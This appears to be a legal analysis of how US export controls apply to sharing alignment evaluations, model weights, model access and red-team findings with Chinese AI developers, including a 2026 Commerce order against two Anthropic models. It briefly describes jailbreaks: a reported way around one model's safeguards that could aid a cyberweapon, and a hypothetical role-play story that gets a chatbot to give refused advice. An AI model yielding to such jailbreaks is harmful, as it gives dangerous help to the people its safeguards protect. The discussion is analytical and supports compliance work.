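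Advanced AI chips and the servers that contain them are still on the Commerce Control List, under ECCNs 3A090 and 4A090. The training methods in most alignment work probably don't count as technology for using these chips, because the chips reach their controlled performance no matter what model someone trains on them. Code that makes thousands of chips work together more efficiently is a harder case, but a company could remove it before sharing the rest.

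The General Technology Note, which contains the "required" condition, also provides that technology required for a controlled product remains controlled even when it applies to a product under lighter controls, according to BIS's *General Technology and Software Notes*. The same document describes License Exception TSU, which can cover the minimum information that a customer needs to install, operate or repair an authorized product, so far as this ensures "safe and efficient use". The exception excludes development and production technology, so it wouldn't cover a controlled alignment technique.

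### Dangerous content inside a test

An evaluation can contain controlled answers even if its method is harmless. BIS (2023) identifies the main entries for pathogens and toxins as ECCNs 1C351, 1C353, 1C354, 1E001 and 1E351. The "C" entries cover materials. *Export Controlled Materials*, a guide for researchers at the American university RPI, places human and animal pathogens under 1C351 and plant pathogens under 1C354. Information about how to produce the listed materials falls mainly under 1E001.

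Chemical tests raise similar questions. ECCN 1C350 lists chemicals that can be made into weapons. According to BIS, related technology may fall under 1E001, under 1E350 if it concerns production facilities, or under 1E351 if it concerns disposal.

The "required" condition limits these entries. Advice on keeping equipment sterile is as useful in a brewery as in a weapons laboratory, so it is unlikely to be "required" for a listed pathogen. An unpublished solution to the step that makes a listed virus hard to grow probably is "required". Lawyers would disagree most about a technique that works equally well for a listed virus and a harmless relative. One could argue that the technique isn't "peculiarly" responsible for producing the listed virus, and another could reply that BIS's definition allows different products to share required technology.

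Some biological information falls under the State Department's arms rules, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), instead of the EAR. Category XIV(b) of State's Munitions List covers biological agents modified to increase their ability to cause casualties or certain other harms. A test of whether a model can help make a virus deadlier might therefore contain ITAR technical data. China is under a US arms embargo, so State is unlikely to approve the export.

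Tests about conventional weapons need the same check. BIS's *Definitions of terms as used in the Export Administration Regulations* uses the example of military aircraft under ECCN 9A610, where any technology peculiar to making the aircraft "for military use" counts as "required", however minor. An answer key could therefore contain controlled technology even if it falls far short of a complete design.

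Nuclear questions may fall under the rules of two or three other agencies. In the eCFR's *The Commerce Control List*, the entries for nuclear software and technology, 0D001 and 0E001, are now only cross-references to the ITAR, with a note about the rules of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Energy Department. The Energy Department's rules on assistance to foreign nuclear programs are in 10 CFR part 810. If an answer key explains unpublished details of uranium enrichment, the company may need the Energy Department's authorization, even with a favorable answer from BIS.

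### Recipients and their owners

Finding a developer's name on the Entity List is easy, but checking its owners can take much longer.

BIS published its 50 percent rule, known as the Affiliates Rule, on September 30, 2025. The rule counts direct and indirect holdings together (BIS, 2025). If a listed university owned 30 percent of an AI start-up and a listed chipmaker owned 20 percent, the restrictions would apply to the start-up because the two stakes add up to 50 percent. They would also apply to any company in which the start-up held half the shares.

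The law firm Thompson Hine notes in *White House Announces One Year Suspension of the BIS Affiliates Rule* (2025) that BIS modeled the Affiliates Rule on the Treasury Department's 50 percent rule for sanctions. The BIS rule also covers companies whose owners are on the Military End-User List, a separate BIS list of foreign military organizations and suppliers.

The rule was in force for about six weeks before BIS suspended it for one year from November 10, 2025, as part of a trade agreement with China. Egan, Fisch and colleagues (2025), in *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year*, warned that it would return automatically on November 10, 2026 unless BIS took further action. The current extension continues the suspension to January 10, 2027. BIS filed it on November 5, 2026, and published it as *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) on November 9, the last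 day of the original suspension.

In a matching move the same day, China's Commerce Ministry extended its suspension of export controls on 16 American entities by two months, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). BIS says it will consider public comments on the Affiliates Rule in future rulemakings, so it could still revise the rule. If it does nothing, the original version takes effect again in January.

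For now, an American laboratory can send an EAR99 grading guide to an unlisted subsidiary of a listed company, unless it knows the subsidiary will pass the guide to its parent. Agreeing to send monthly updates is riskier, because the December update might need no license while the one in late January does. A company that wants a lasting exchange should therefore look up the Chinese partner's owners now.

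### Military and intelligence uses

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has different rules for the Chinese armed forces in general and for their intelligence organizations. Under its *Restrictions on certain 'military end uses' or 'military end users'*, the general military rule for China applies only to items listed by ECCN in a special supplement, and an EAR99 evaluation method isn't among them. For Russia and Belarus, BIS says the rule covers all items subject to the EAR.

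The military-intelligence rule does apply to EAR99 methods. Under BIS's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*, it applies when the exporter knows that Chinese military intelligence is one of the intended users, even if there are others. The rule names the Intelligence Bureau of the Joint Staff Department but also covers the armed forces' other intelligence and reconnaissance organizations.

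An American company could be free to send a reliability test to an unlisted Chinese manufacturer that supplies army trucks, if no other restriction applies. It would need a license to send the same test to a contractor that it knew would use the test to prepare a model for the Intelligence Bureau.

### Helping a Chinese laboratory train its model

An American engineer who spends a month advising a Chinese laboratory on alignment training, using only published papers, exports no controlled technology. But section 744.6 of the EAR could still apply, because it restricts the activities of "US persons" as well as their exports.

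For this section, US persons include citizens, permanent residents, refugees and other protected individuals, American companies and their foreign branches, and anyone in the United States. A Chinese citizen on a work visa in San Francisco is therefore a US person when they advise a laboratory in Beijing, even though they are a foreign person when a colleague shows them controlled code.

The eCFR's *Restrictions on specific activities of “U.S. persons”* (section 744.6) requires a US person to have a BIS license to "support" certain work on nuclear explosives, missiles, or chemical or biological weapons, or to support military-intelligence uses or users in China. Support includes performing any contract, service or employment that the person knows "may assist or benefit" one of these uses or users. The help doesn't have to be important, and the section has no exception for help that makes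 a model safer.

Section 744.6 excludes published information from its limits on helping Chinese chipmakers, but not from its separate limits on supporting weapons programs and military intelligence. If the engineer knew that the advice would benefit the Intelligence Bureau, relying on published papers would not clearly be a defense. BIS denies licenses for support that would contribute materially to the weapons programs, and it reviews applications to support military intelligence with a presumption of denial.

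BIS's *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (May 13, 2025) explains how these limits might apply to AI and describes three activities that may need a license. Two involve supplying or redirecting advanced chips and other "commodities" to train models on behalf of companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. These two activities don't include sharing an alignment technique, because the EAR define commodities to exclude technology and software.

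The third activity, which is more relevant, is a US person providing support or performing a service while knowing that this "may assist the training of AI models" for such companies. BIS lists all three activities under the condition that there is knowledge that the model will be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. That condition makes the statement consistent with section 744.6, which does not generally prohibit Americans from helping Chinese companies train models. Without it, the quoted words would cover almost any useful advice on alignment training.

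Lawyers may still advise their clients to be more cautious. In *US Export Controls On "AI Diffusion" Officially Paused* (2025), the law firm WilmerHale describes the statement as nonregulatory but argues that it gives exporters "knowledge" that can trigger a license requirement. The firm includes the weapons and military-intelligence condition when it explains the statement, but omits it when it predicts more enforcement against services that help train Chinese models. A company that reads only the prediction could conclude that all such help is risky.

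BIS describes training as feeding large quantities of data into a model and using optimization algorithms to improve its performance. Much alignment training fits this description because it uses the same basic process to change how a model behaves. Running an evaluation does not fit it, but the policy might still apply if the evaluator knows the developer will use the results in further training.

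Whether alignment help counts as support depends mainly on who will use the model and what the helper knows about them. Advising a consumer chatbot company with no known military links is unlikely to count, but advising a laboratory on a model it is building for the Intelligence Bureau almost certainly would, even if the advice only made the model more honest.

The rule is harder to apply to a popular general-purpose model. Suppose news reports suggest that Chinese military-intelligence analysts already use the model, along with millions of civilians. One lawyer might conclude that an engineer who makes any improvement to it knows the work "may assist" those analysts, because awareness of a high probability counts as knowledge. Another might object that this reading would count help with almost any successful Chinese product as support, and that the engineer must know of a more specific connection.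 Neither section 744.6 nor the policy statement settles which reading is correct.

BIS can tell a particular company that an activity needs a license. It can do this orally if it follows up in writing within two working days. But section 744.6 applies even without notice, so a company can't assume that it needs no license just because it hasn't heard from BIS.

### Four cases

Suppose an American laboratory wants to send four unpublished things to a Chinese developer that is not on the Entity List, has no listed owners and has no known links to military intelligence or weapons programs.

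A grading rubric is the easiest to send. Graders use it to score whether an AI agent was honest about the work it finished, and it contains no dangerous technical data. No ECCN appears to cover it, so it needs no license. Lawyers might disagree about whether the rubric counts as technology, but this would matter only if the recipient or the use were restricted. If the recipient were on the Entity List, for example, a lawyer who considered the rubric technology would say it needs a license, while another lawyer might allow the transfer without one. The laboratory could avoid the question by publishing the rubric.

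A biology test set with answers is the most likely of the four to need a license. The laboratory should separate questions that draw on published textbooks from unpublished instructions for producing listed pathogens, which probably fall under ECCN 1E001. It should also look for material about making pathogens deadlier, which may fall under the State Department's jurisdiction. An answer that an expert assembled from public papers may be the hardest part to classify. Each fact is public, but the expert's notes on which published steps fail and how to correct them are new. A careful lawyer would treat those notes as unpublished technology.

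The laboratory could send the scoring software without the answer key and let the developer's own biologists write one. It would still have to check the questions, because a detailed multiple-choice question can reveal most of a method.

An alignment training recipe is technology and its code is software, and the EAR almost certainly cover both while they remain unpublished. But because the Commerce Control List has no entry for AI models in general, both are probably EAR99 and can be shared without a license. The laboratory should check the training examples for biological or hacking content and remove any code for running large groups of chips. If the package includes a trained "reward model", which scores another model's answers during training, the reward model's weights need separate analysis.

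Lawyers are more likely to disagree about what precautions are needed if American engineers help the developer adapt the recipe after delivery. A lawyer who reads the May 2025 policy broadly might want written assurances about the model's customers, while one who reads it narrowly might be satisfied with ordinary checks that find no sign of military-intelligence or weapons use. The recipe may help a competitor more than the biology test would, yet it faces fewer restrictions because the control list includes pathogens but not methods for making AI models more reliable. People who want exchange to stay narrow can reasonably see this as a gap in the law.

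An interpretability tool is software for examining a model's internal calculations to find out how the model reaches its answers. A general-purpose tool and its manual are probably EAR99. The laboratory should remove any example analyses of its own models, because these could reveal unpublished design details that it needs to classify separately and may want to keep secret.

The laboratory could instead keep the tool on its own servers, have the developer upload a model, and send the developer a report. Lawyers might disagree about whether the report is technology for improving the model, much like an engineer's written advice, or only a description of something the developer already owns. This developer's report would probably need no license on either view, but if the developer were on the Entity List, the choice between them could determine whether the laboratory may send the report.

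## Model weights, model access and foreign staff

A reward model, like any other AI model, consists of weights, and anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run it. The Commerce Control List has had no entry for weights since November 2026, when BIS removed ECCN 4E091, which it had never enforced. A company still can't rely on the list alone, because in June 2026 the Commerce Department stopped foreigners from using two of Anthropic's models by sending a letter to that company alone.

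### The weight controls of 2025

The Biden administration announced the AI Diffusion Rule on January 13, 2025, in its final week in office. The rule limited where companies could send advanced chips and created a new export control entry, ECCN 4E091, for the weights of "closed-weight" models, which the public can't download. The entry applied to models trained with at least 10^26 computational operations. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025) put this at roughly double the computation used to train the most advanced models of the time, so the entry would not have affected any existing model.

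BIS used the amount of training as a stand-in for a model's abilities. According to ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*, the total included pre-training, in which a model learns from large amounts of data, and any later training. Alignment training therefore counted toward the threshold in the same way as training that made the model more capable.

The entry did not cover open-weight models, which anyone can download. It could cover the new weights if a company trained such a model further and kept the result private, but only if the extra training exceeded both 2.5 × 10^25 operations and a quarter of the total. Suppose the original model took 9 × 10^25 operations. Adding 2 × 10^25 would bring the total above 10^26, but the extra training would be too small for the entry to apply. Adding 4 × 10^25 instead would be enough, because that is more than a quarter of the new total of 1.3 × 10^26.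 A company that gave an open model a modest amount of honesty training would probably have stayed outside the entry.

The rule also excluded any closed model that had received less training than it would take to match the best open-weight model. The release of a stronger open-weight model could therefore have exempted more closed models from control.

Sending covered weights to China would have required a license, and BIS would have reviewed applications with a presumption of denial. But Perkins Coie notes that the control did not apply to deemed exports to "permanent regular employees" of companies headquartered in the United States or one of 18 close partners. A Chinese citizen with a permanent job at a San Francisco laboratory could therefore have opened the weights at work without a license.

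Companies were supposed to start complying with the AI Diffusion Rule on May 15, 2025. Two days earlier, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that it was rescinding the rule and had told its officials not to enforce it. BIS promised to publish a regulation formalizing the rescission, but the formal rescission did not take effect until November 19, 2026. In the meantime, Baker McKenzie's *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule* pointed out that the text of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) had not changed, and BIS's April 2026 text still contained a related provision on foreign-made weights.

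Some commentary dates the rescission earlier. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, writes that President Trump rescinded the rule "immediately" on returning to office, while the Harvard Law Review essay on the Anthropic order says that BIS rescinded it in May 2025. The difference has some legal significance, because a company that sent covered weights abroad in early 2026 was relying on a promise not to enforce a rule that was still formally in effect.

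With the entry gone, unpublished weights are probably EAR99 if the EAR cover them. A laboratory could then send a reward model to an unlisted Chinese developer without a license, unless it knew of a prohibited military-intelligence or weapons use. By the same reasoning, it could send the weights of its most powerful model, though it has strong commercial reasons not to. BIS could close this gap quickly. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) suggests that it could use ECCN 0Y521, a temporary category for items that BIS wants to control while it decides on a permanent classification.

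### What foreign staff may see

A Chinese citizen on a work visa can do most alignment research at an American laboratory without a deemed-export license, because most alignment methods are probably EAR99. Particular files may still require a license, such as an answer key that contains unpublished instructions for producing a listed pathogen.

According to the Harvard Law Review essay, showing someone such a file can release it, but BIS explained in 2016 that "merely seeing an item briefly" is not necessarily a release, and that "potential access" is not one unless it reveals the technology. So an employee whose password would open the pathogen file has received nothing until they open it, though the laboratory would need good records to show that they never opened it.

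For software, the deemed-export rule covers source code, which programmers write and can read, but not object code, which computers run. A Chinese engineer in San Francisco may run a controlled program without a deemed-export license if they see neither its source code nor other controlled technology, but sending the same program to Beijing would still be an export.

BIS looks at a person's latest citizenship or permanent residency, so a Chinese citizen who has since become a permanent resident of Canada counts as Canadian. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed exports*, a company can ask BIS about someone whose status is unclear, for example because of possible involvement with prohibited organizations. BIS then examines the person's family, professional, financial and employment ties.

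The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sometimes exempts foreign staff from its China controls entirely. Besides the 2025 exemption for model weights, it excludes deemed exports from a license requirement for certain chipmaking equipment, software and technology.

**Restricting access to files.** If only one file in a project is controlled, a laboratory can restrict that file and let its Chinese researchers work on the rest. For example, it can keep the pathogen answers in a separate folder from the scoring code, and open that folder only to staff who need no license or already have one. The restriction also has to cover meetings and chat channels, since reading an answer aloud to a colleague releases it. The laboratory also has to check any internal AI assistant that searches company files, because it might quote the answers to someone who can't open the folder.

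System administrators are a special problem because they can often open every file. If the laboratory encrypts the folder end to end to the standard in the EAR, a Chinese administrator who can reach the encrypted files but doesn't have the key has not received the technology.

In 2011, BIS decided that cloud computing providers do not need deemed-export licenses for foreign administrators who maintain their systems. According to Davis Wright Tremaine (2013), BIS reasoned that the provider was not itself exporting anything. That reasoning may not extend to an AI laboratory, because the laboratory owns the files its administrators can read, whereas a cloud provider's systems mostly hold other people's files.

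**Offices abroad.** If a laboratory's London office shows controlled technology to a Chinese employee, this may count as a "deemed reexport" to China under the EAR. The Bureau of Industry and Security exempts some of these releases. To qualify for one exemption, the London office must be authorized to hold the technology, and the employee must have a permanent, regular job there. The office must also have effective procedures against diversion, screen the employee for "substantive contacts" with people from China and certain other countries, have the employee sign a nondisclosure agreement, and keep records for at least five years.

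The exemption applies only to releases by organizations outside the United States. A Chinese biologist who passed the screening might therefore be allowed to read a file in the London office that the San Francisco office could not show them without a license.

### The June 2026 order

Commerce can restrict an item without adding it to the control list by sending a company an "is-informed" letter, which tells the company that it needs a license. The letter takes effect immediately and requires no public rulemaking. Rozenshtein notes that the department previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

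Anthropic received such a letter at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on June 12, 2026. According to Mayer Brown, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter, which required a license for any export or transfer of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including to any foreign person anywhere in the world. It also applied to foreign employees at Anthropic's American offices. The company could not quickly separate foreign users from Americans, so it shut off both models for everyone.

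The government and Anthropic disagreed about whether the danger justified this. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said a partner trusted by both sides had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could help make a cyberweapon work. He also said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. The partner was reportedly Amazon, an investor in Anthropic. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow "jailbreak", a way around a model's safeguards. It said the demonstration it reviewed had found a few minor, known flaws, and that other public models could find them too.

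This disagreement matters legally as well as politically. Rozenshtein argues that a ban on all foreign access would have to rest on the claim that Anthropic's safeguards were inadequate, which the two sides disputed.

The order also interrupted safety work. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, was evaluating the two models when it lost access, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Rozenshtein warned that even a narrower control covering only the weights could keep foreign employees from fixing the problems that worried the government.

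Lutnick partly relaxed the order in a second letter on June 26. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) quotes the passage that let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to a list of trusted partners, their foreign employees, and "Anthropic's foreign national employees" without a license. The passage makes no exception for Chinese citizens, so it apparently covered them too. The letter did not lift the license requirement for Fable 5.

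Commerce lifted the restrictions on both models on June 30 (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Fox Business). The order had lasted 18 days.

### Whether access is an export

Commerce gave two legal grounds for the June 12 letter. One was section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act, which allows interim controls on emerging and foundational technologies essential to national security. The other was section 744.22 of the EAR, which lets BIS require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence in China, Russia or certain other countries.

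The second ground is poorly suited to a worldwide ban. Mayer Brown found no precedent for using this section against every foreign person, regardless of country or use. Commerce could argue that any foreign user might pass help from the models to Chinese or Russian intelligence, and the firm accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave Commerce some basis for concern. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, the letter did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models would serve.

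This objection would help a Chinese evaluator much less than it would help a Canadian customer, because section 744.22 names China. If BIS wrote a new order that applied only to users in China, the evaluator would have to argue either that the risk was too small or that using a model over the internet is not an export.

BIS has issued three advisory opinions that support the second argument. In the first, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) concluded that renting out computing power over the internet was not subject to the EAR, because the provider did not ship or transmit any commodity, software or technology to the customer. The provider also did not have to ask about customers' nationality. The 2011 opinion on foreign administrators relied on the same reasoning. DeButts (2014) reads the opinions as meaning that providers don't have to police their customers' exports.

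The third opinion concerns the arrangement closest to a modern AI service. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), foreign customers used a program on an American server without downloading it. They sent in data, and the server sent back the results. BIS found no export of software, but added that there "may be export of technology in this context".

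That qualification matters for AI because an AI company supplies the model, and the model's answers can contain technical information that the customer never had. In the 2009 opinion, the customers supplied their own data and programs, and the provider could not see what they ran. BIS also warned in 2009 that different facts could lead to different obligations. The opinions are therefore good evidence that a user doesn't receive the model's weights or software, but they don't establish that every answer is free of controlled technology.

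Commerce could argue that giving a competitor access to a model is an export, because the competitor can copy the model's abilities through distillation, which has much the same effect as handing over the model. The Harvard Law Review essay replies that people can also work out source code from object code, with difficulty, yet giving a foreign person object code in the United States is not a deemed export. By analogy, the possibility of distillation should not turn access into a release. This is a good argument for foreign users in the United States, but it is weaker for someone in Beijing, since sending object code abroad is an export. For that person, the better argument is that the company has not sent any code.

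Another theory, suggested by Rozenshtein, is that some of a model's answers could themselves be "technology", for example if they contain information necessary to develop controlled hacking tools. An unpublished answer of this kind might need a license. But most answers contain no such information, and many repeat published information. The Harvard essay also notes that the June order restricted the models as a whole without specifying which controlled items their answers would help someone make.

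Commerce could also argue that the 2018 act allows it to control access even if the current definition of "export" does not. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) states in Part 734 that its definitions describe how far it has used its powers, not the limits of those powers. However, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 to extend BIS's authority to remote access, which suggests that many lawmakers thought BIS lacked it.

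The current text of the EAR is better read as not treating ordinary access to a model as an export of the model. Commerce has a stronger case that the model's individual answers are exports.

**The lawsuit.** On June 23, 2026, Legion LegalTech, a California company that makes software for lawyers, asked a federal court in Washington, DC, to set the order aside. Some of its developers, Canadians working in Canada, had lost access to the models. The company claimed that the order went beyond what the Export Control Reform Act allows (MLex, *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US*, 2026). It also argued that the model and its answers may be "informational materials", which Congress has protected from some sanctions, but the Harvard essay notes that this protection is not part of the EAR.

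Commerce lifted the order a week after Legion sued. No ruling on the order's legality is known as of December 2026. The government could argue that the case became moot once customers regained access, while Legion could reply that Commerce might issue a similar order at any time. Without a ruling, companies have to judge for themselves how much protection the old advisory opinions still offer. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised them to consider whether they need internal controls for checking users' nationality. BIS had told cloud providers in 2009 that they did not need to ask about nationality.

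### Giving Chinese evaluators access

The rules for Chinese evaluators depend on what they receive. The table covers evaluators who work in China for an unlisted organization with no listed owners and no known links to military intelligence or weapons programs.

| What the evaluators receive | Likely position as of December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary answers from a public model | Probably no export of the model, and no license for most answers |
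| Answers from a version without safeguards | Probably no export of the model, but a dangerous answer could need a license |
| Records of the model's internal calculations | Possibly an export of technology about the model, probably EAR99 |
| The weights | An export if the EAR cover them, probably EAR99 |

Evaluators often want a version of the model without safeguards, because they are testing its capabilities rather than its refusals. In a biology test, they try to get the model to produce dangerous instructions. If it combines published facts into a new method for growing a listed pathogen, its answer might fall under ECCN 1E001, and the company would have sent it to China.

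The company could avoid this by having American staff run the test in the United States. The Chinese evaluators would send their questions and a grading key, and the staff would return only the scores. Receiving the questions is not an export. The evaluators would have to trust the American company to run the test honestly, and they could not follow up on an interesting answer. For an honesty test, where the answers contain nothing dangerous, the evaluators could question the model themselves.

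Evaluators may also need technical help. BIS said in 2009 that unpublished manuals, instructions and consulting about how to use a computing service are subject to the EAR if the provider sends them to a customer. An AI company that explains its unpublished tools to Chinese evaluators is probably exporting technology, even if access to the model is not an export. The explanation will usually be classified as EAR99, so the company can normally give it to an unlisted organization.

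**Listed organizations.** If the evaluators work for a university on the Entity List, that explanation would generally need a license. Whether they could use the model at all would depend on whether access counts as an export, which is disputed. If it does not, the Entity List would not apply to it. A cautious lawyer might still worry about a provision BIS adopted in December 2024, which puts the same controls on a software key as on the program it unlocks. The government could try to apply this to the login codes that let customers use a model. The company could answer that its codes open a service and do not unlock a copy of any software, which seems the more natural reading.

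Davis Wright Tremaine notes that Treasury might restrict cloud services to sanctioned people or countries even where BIS does not, so the company should check Treasury's sanctions lists before it opens an account. Section 744.6 could also apply. BIS said in 2009 that the section's limits on helping missile, chemical and biological weapons programs cover cloud services, and the section now also restricts support for Chinese military intelligence. The November 2026 computing rule is less relevant because it concerns advanced chips in data centers that sell large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies.

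The distillation dispute gives companies their own reasons for caution. American developers already restrict where their services can be used, so a company might have to make an exception before Chinese evaluators could start. The company could limit the evaluators to the number of questions the test requires. A few thousand answers would give a competitor far less to train on than the billions of tokens described in the September 2026 distillation advisory.

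A joint evaluation should also have a plan for sudden loss of access. Commerce might send the American company a letter like the one in June when a Chinese safety laboratory is halfway through a six-week study. If the laboratory has already given the company its remaining questions, American staff can finish the study. Whether they may then send the results to China would depend on the letter's wording and on what the results reveal.

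### Chinese researchers after the order

Commerce's June 2026 order treated a Chinese alignment researcher at Anthropic more strictly than the 2025 AI Diffusion Rule would have. The rule would have let a permanent employee work directly with controlled weights, whereas the order required a license even to use the finished models. Commerce let foreign staff use Mythos 5 again after two weeks, and Fable 5 four days later.

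No general rule now requires a laboratory to keep Chinese staff away from its own models. But after the June letter, a manager might hesitate to put a Chinese researcher in charge of monitoring a new model, in case another letter bars that person from the work overnight. A better precaution would be to train a second person who needs no license, so that the researcher keeps the job and the monitoring can continue if such a letter arrives. Rozenshtein warns that lasting controls on weights would make it very difficult for American laboratories to get the foreign talent they depend on. Safety teams could also lose people who understand both American methods and the Chinese laboratories that might use them.

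## Vulnerability and red-team findings under cybersecurity controls

Commerce issued its June 2026 order because Anthropic's models might help hackers, but the Commerce Control List already had entries for hacking tools. These entries matter to AI companies because much safety testing is "red-teaming", in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. The testers may find software flaws and produce attack code and attack tools. Some of these would help a Chinese developer protect its own systems.

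The cybersecurity entries have an exclusion for people who are fixing a flaw. Unlike the exclusions for published information and fundamental research, it applies only if the purpose is protective.

### What the entries cover

The entries use the term "intrusion software", which the Bureau of Industry and Security defines as software specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools, such as antivirus programs, or to defeat "protective countermeasures". The software must also extract or change data, or alter a program's normal operation so that outside instructions can run. Protective countermeasures are techniques for running code safely, such as sandboxing, which confines a program to a closed-off part of a computer. Many exploits, or code that uses a flaw to break into a system, fit the definition of intrusion software.

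BIS does not control intrusion software itself under these entries. It controls the tools and knowledge behind it, according to BIS's *Information Security Controls* (2021):

- ECCN 4A005 covers systems and equipment specially designed or modified to generate, command and control, or deliver intrusion software.
- ECCN 4D004 covers software for the same purposes.
- ECCN 4E001.a includes technology for developing, producing or using those tools.
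- ECCN 4E001.c covers technology for developing intrusion software.

A program that delivers exploits to other computers and then directs them would probably fall under 4D004. An unpublished explanation of how to write code that escapes a particular sandbox could fall under 4E001.c.

BIS's *EAR 'cyber rule' FAQs* (2022) confirms that the entries do not cover unpublished exploits, which BIS classifies as EAR99. They also don't cover information about the discovery of a flaw, descriptions of attackers' tactics, warnings to a network's owner of a possible break-in, or scanners that find flaws without exploiting them.

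Other controls can still apply. Military hacking code may fall under the State Department's arms rules, and many commercial attack tools fall under the encryption entries because they encrypt their traffic. In 2022, BIS barred exporters from using the encryption license exception for certain hacking tools if they know someone will use the tools on a system without its owner's permission. Soliman, De and Nadadur's *Applying Commerce Dept.'s New Cybersecurity Export Rule* (2022) explains that this closed a potential loophole.

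### Why BIS wrote an exclusion

The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate their export controls on arms and dual-use goods, agreed to the controls in 2013. BIS proposed a US version in May 2015, in the Federal Register's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015), and received almost 300 comments. According to BIS, many commenters said the entries were too broad and would require licenses for legitimate security work. Many also warned that the control on technology for developing intrusion software "could cripple legitimate cybersecurity research".

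A researcher who reports a flaw often has to show the vendor how an attacker could use it. That explanation can be the same information someone would need to write an exploit. Without an exclusion from the controls, an American researcher might have to wait for a license before explaining a flaw to a foreign vendor, while the vendor's customers remained exposed.

The United States renegotiated the controls with the other Wassenaar members in 2016 and 2017 instead of amending its proposal. The members narrowed the entries for tools and agreed to exclude technology exchanged for "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response". BIS adopted these changes in October 2021, and the rule took effect in March 2022.

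Vulnerability disclosure means reporting a vulnerability to, or analyzing it with, "individuals or organizations responsible for conducting or coordinating remediation" in order to resolve it. Cyber incident response means exchanging necessary information about a cybersecurity incident with the same kinds of recipients in order to address it. BIS's examples of recipients include software developers, network administrators and emergency response teams.

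Some commenters on the 2021 rule wanted a wider exclusion because researchers also share exploits and related information for reasons other than fixing a particular flaw. BIS declined, saying that much of what concerned the commenters was not controlled. So a Chinese laboratory that collects unpublished exploit techniques for general study would not qualify for this exclusion, though the exclusion for fundamental research might help if the researchers intended to publish.

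### License Exception ACE and China

The exclusion covers technology but not attack tools, which require License Exception ACE (Authorized Cybersecurity Exports) or a license. *Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE)* (eCFR, August 2026 text) allows exports to most of the world but sets narrower terms for several country groups. China belongs to two of the groups with the tightest limits.

A private company in China can receive an attack tool under ACE for vulnerability disclosure or incident response. Banks, insurers, civil medical institutions and subsidiaries of American companies can receive one for other purposes too. A Chinese "government end user" can't receive one under ACE, even to fix a flaw.

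| What the American company sends to help fix a flaw | Private company in China | Chinese government body |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit code alone | No license under these entries | No license under these entries |
| An unpublished explanation of how to write the exploit | Excluded from 4E001 | Excluded from 4E001 |
| A tool that launches or directs exploits | License Exception ACE | License |

The table assumes that the recipient is responsible for fixing the flaw or coordinating the fix, and that no other restriction applies. The middle row reflects BIS's 2021 statement that the exclusion applies "regardless of the type of end user". BIS says in an FAQ answer that sending "cybersecurity items" to Chinese government users requires a license even for vulnerability disclosure, but this doesn't cover excluded technology, which is not a cybersecurity item.

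Government end users include government-run research institutions and anyone acting on a government's behalf. Utilities, transport companies and certain arms suppliers also count if the state owns at least 25 percent of them, but ACE has no such test for ordinary AI companies. A Chinese start-up with a state investor is therefore not automatically a government end user, though it could become one by working for a ministry.

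One commenter warned BIS that having to check people's government ties would discourage cooperation with foreign researchers. BIS kept the requirement, arguing that it would affect few exchanges. In 2021, it had estimated that about 50 shipments of the newly listed items a year would need a license application, while about 1,010 could use License Exception ACE.

BIS gives the example of an American security specialist who plans a joint exercise to train the defenders of a partner company in a country subject to the same limits as China. ACE would let the specialist share controlled material with the company's own staff without a license, but the specialist needs one because government officials and their technical consultants will also attend. An American laboratory that ran a similar exercise with a Chinese developer would have to check whether any such officials or consultants would be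 there.

ACE is less restrictive for staff in the United States. A laboratory can show a controlled attack tool to a Chinese citizen in its San Francisco office, unless that person is acting for a government or the laboratory has reason to expect misuse.

### Three findings from AI testing

**A way around a model's safeguards.** Suppose American testers discover that a long role-playing story makes a Chinese company's chatbot give advice it normally refuses to give. In an answer about private disclosure, BIS describes a vulnerability as "a weakness in a vendor's software or hardware". A chatbot is software, and its failure to refuse is a weakness, so the finding fits that description. But the description comes from 2022 guidance on computer intrusion that doesn't discuss AI models, and a lawyer could object that persuading a chatbot to give bad advice isn't breaking into anything.

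The dispute usually makes no difference, because a report needs the exclusion only if 4E001 would otherwise cover it. A prompt that defeats a chatbot's refusal training is probably not intrusion software, because that training is not a technique for making code run safely. A report on such a prompt would then be EAR99 at most.

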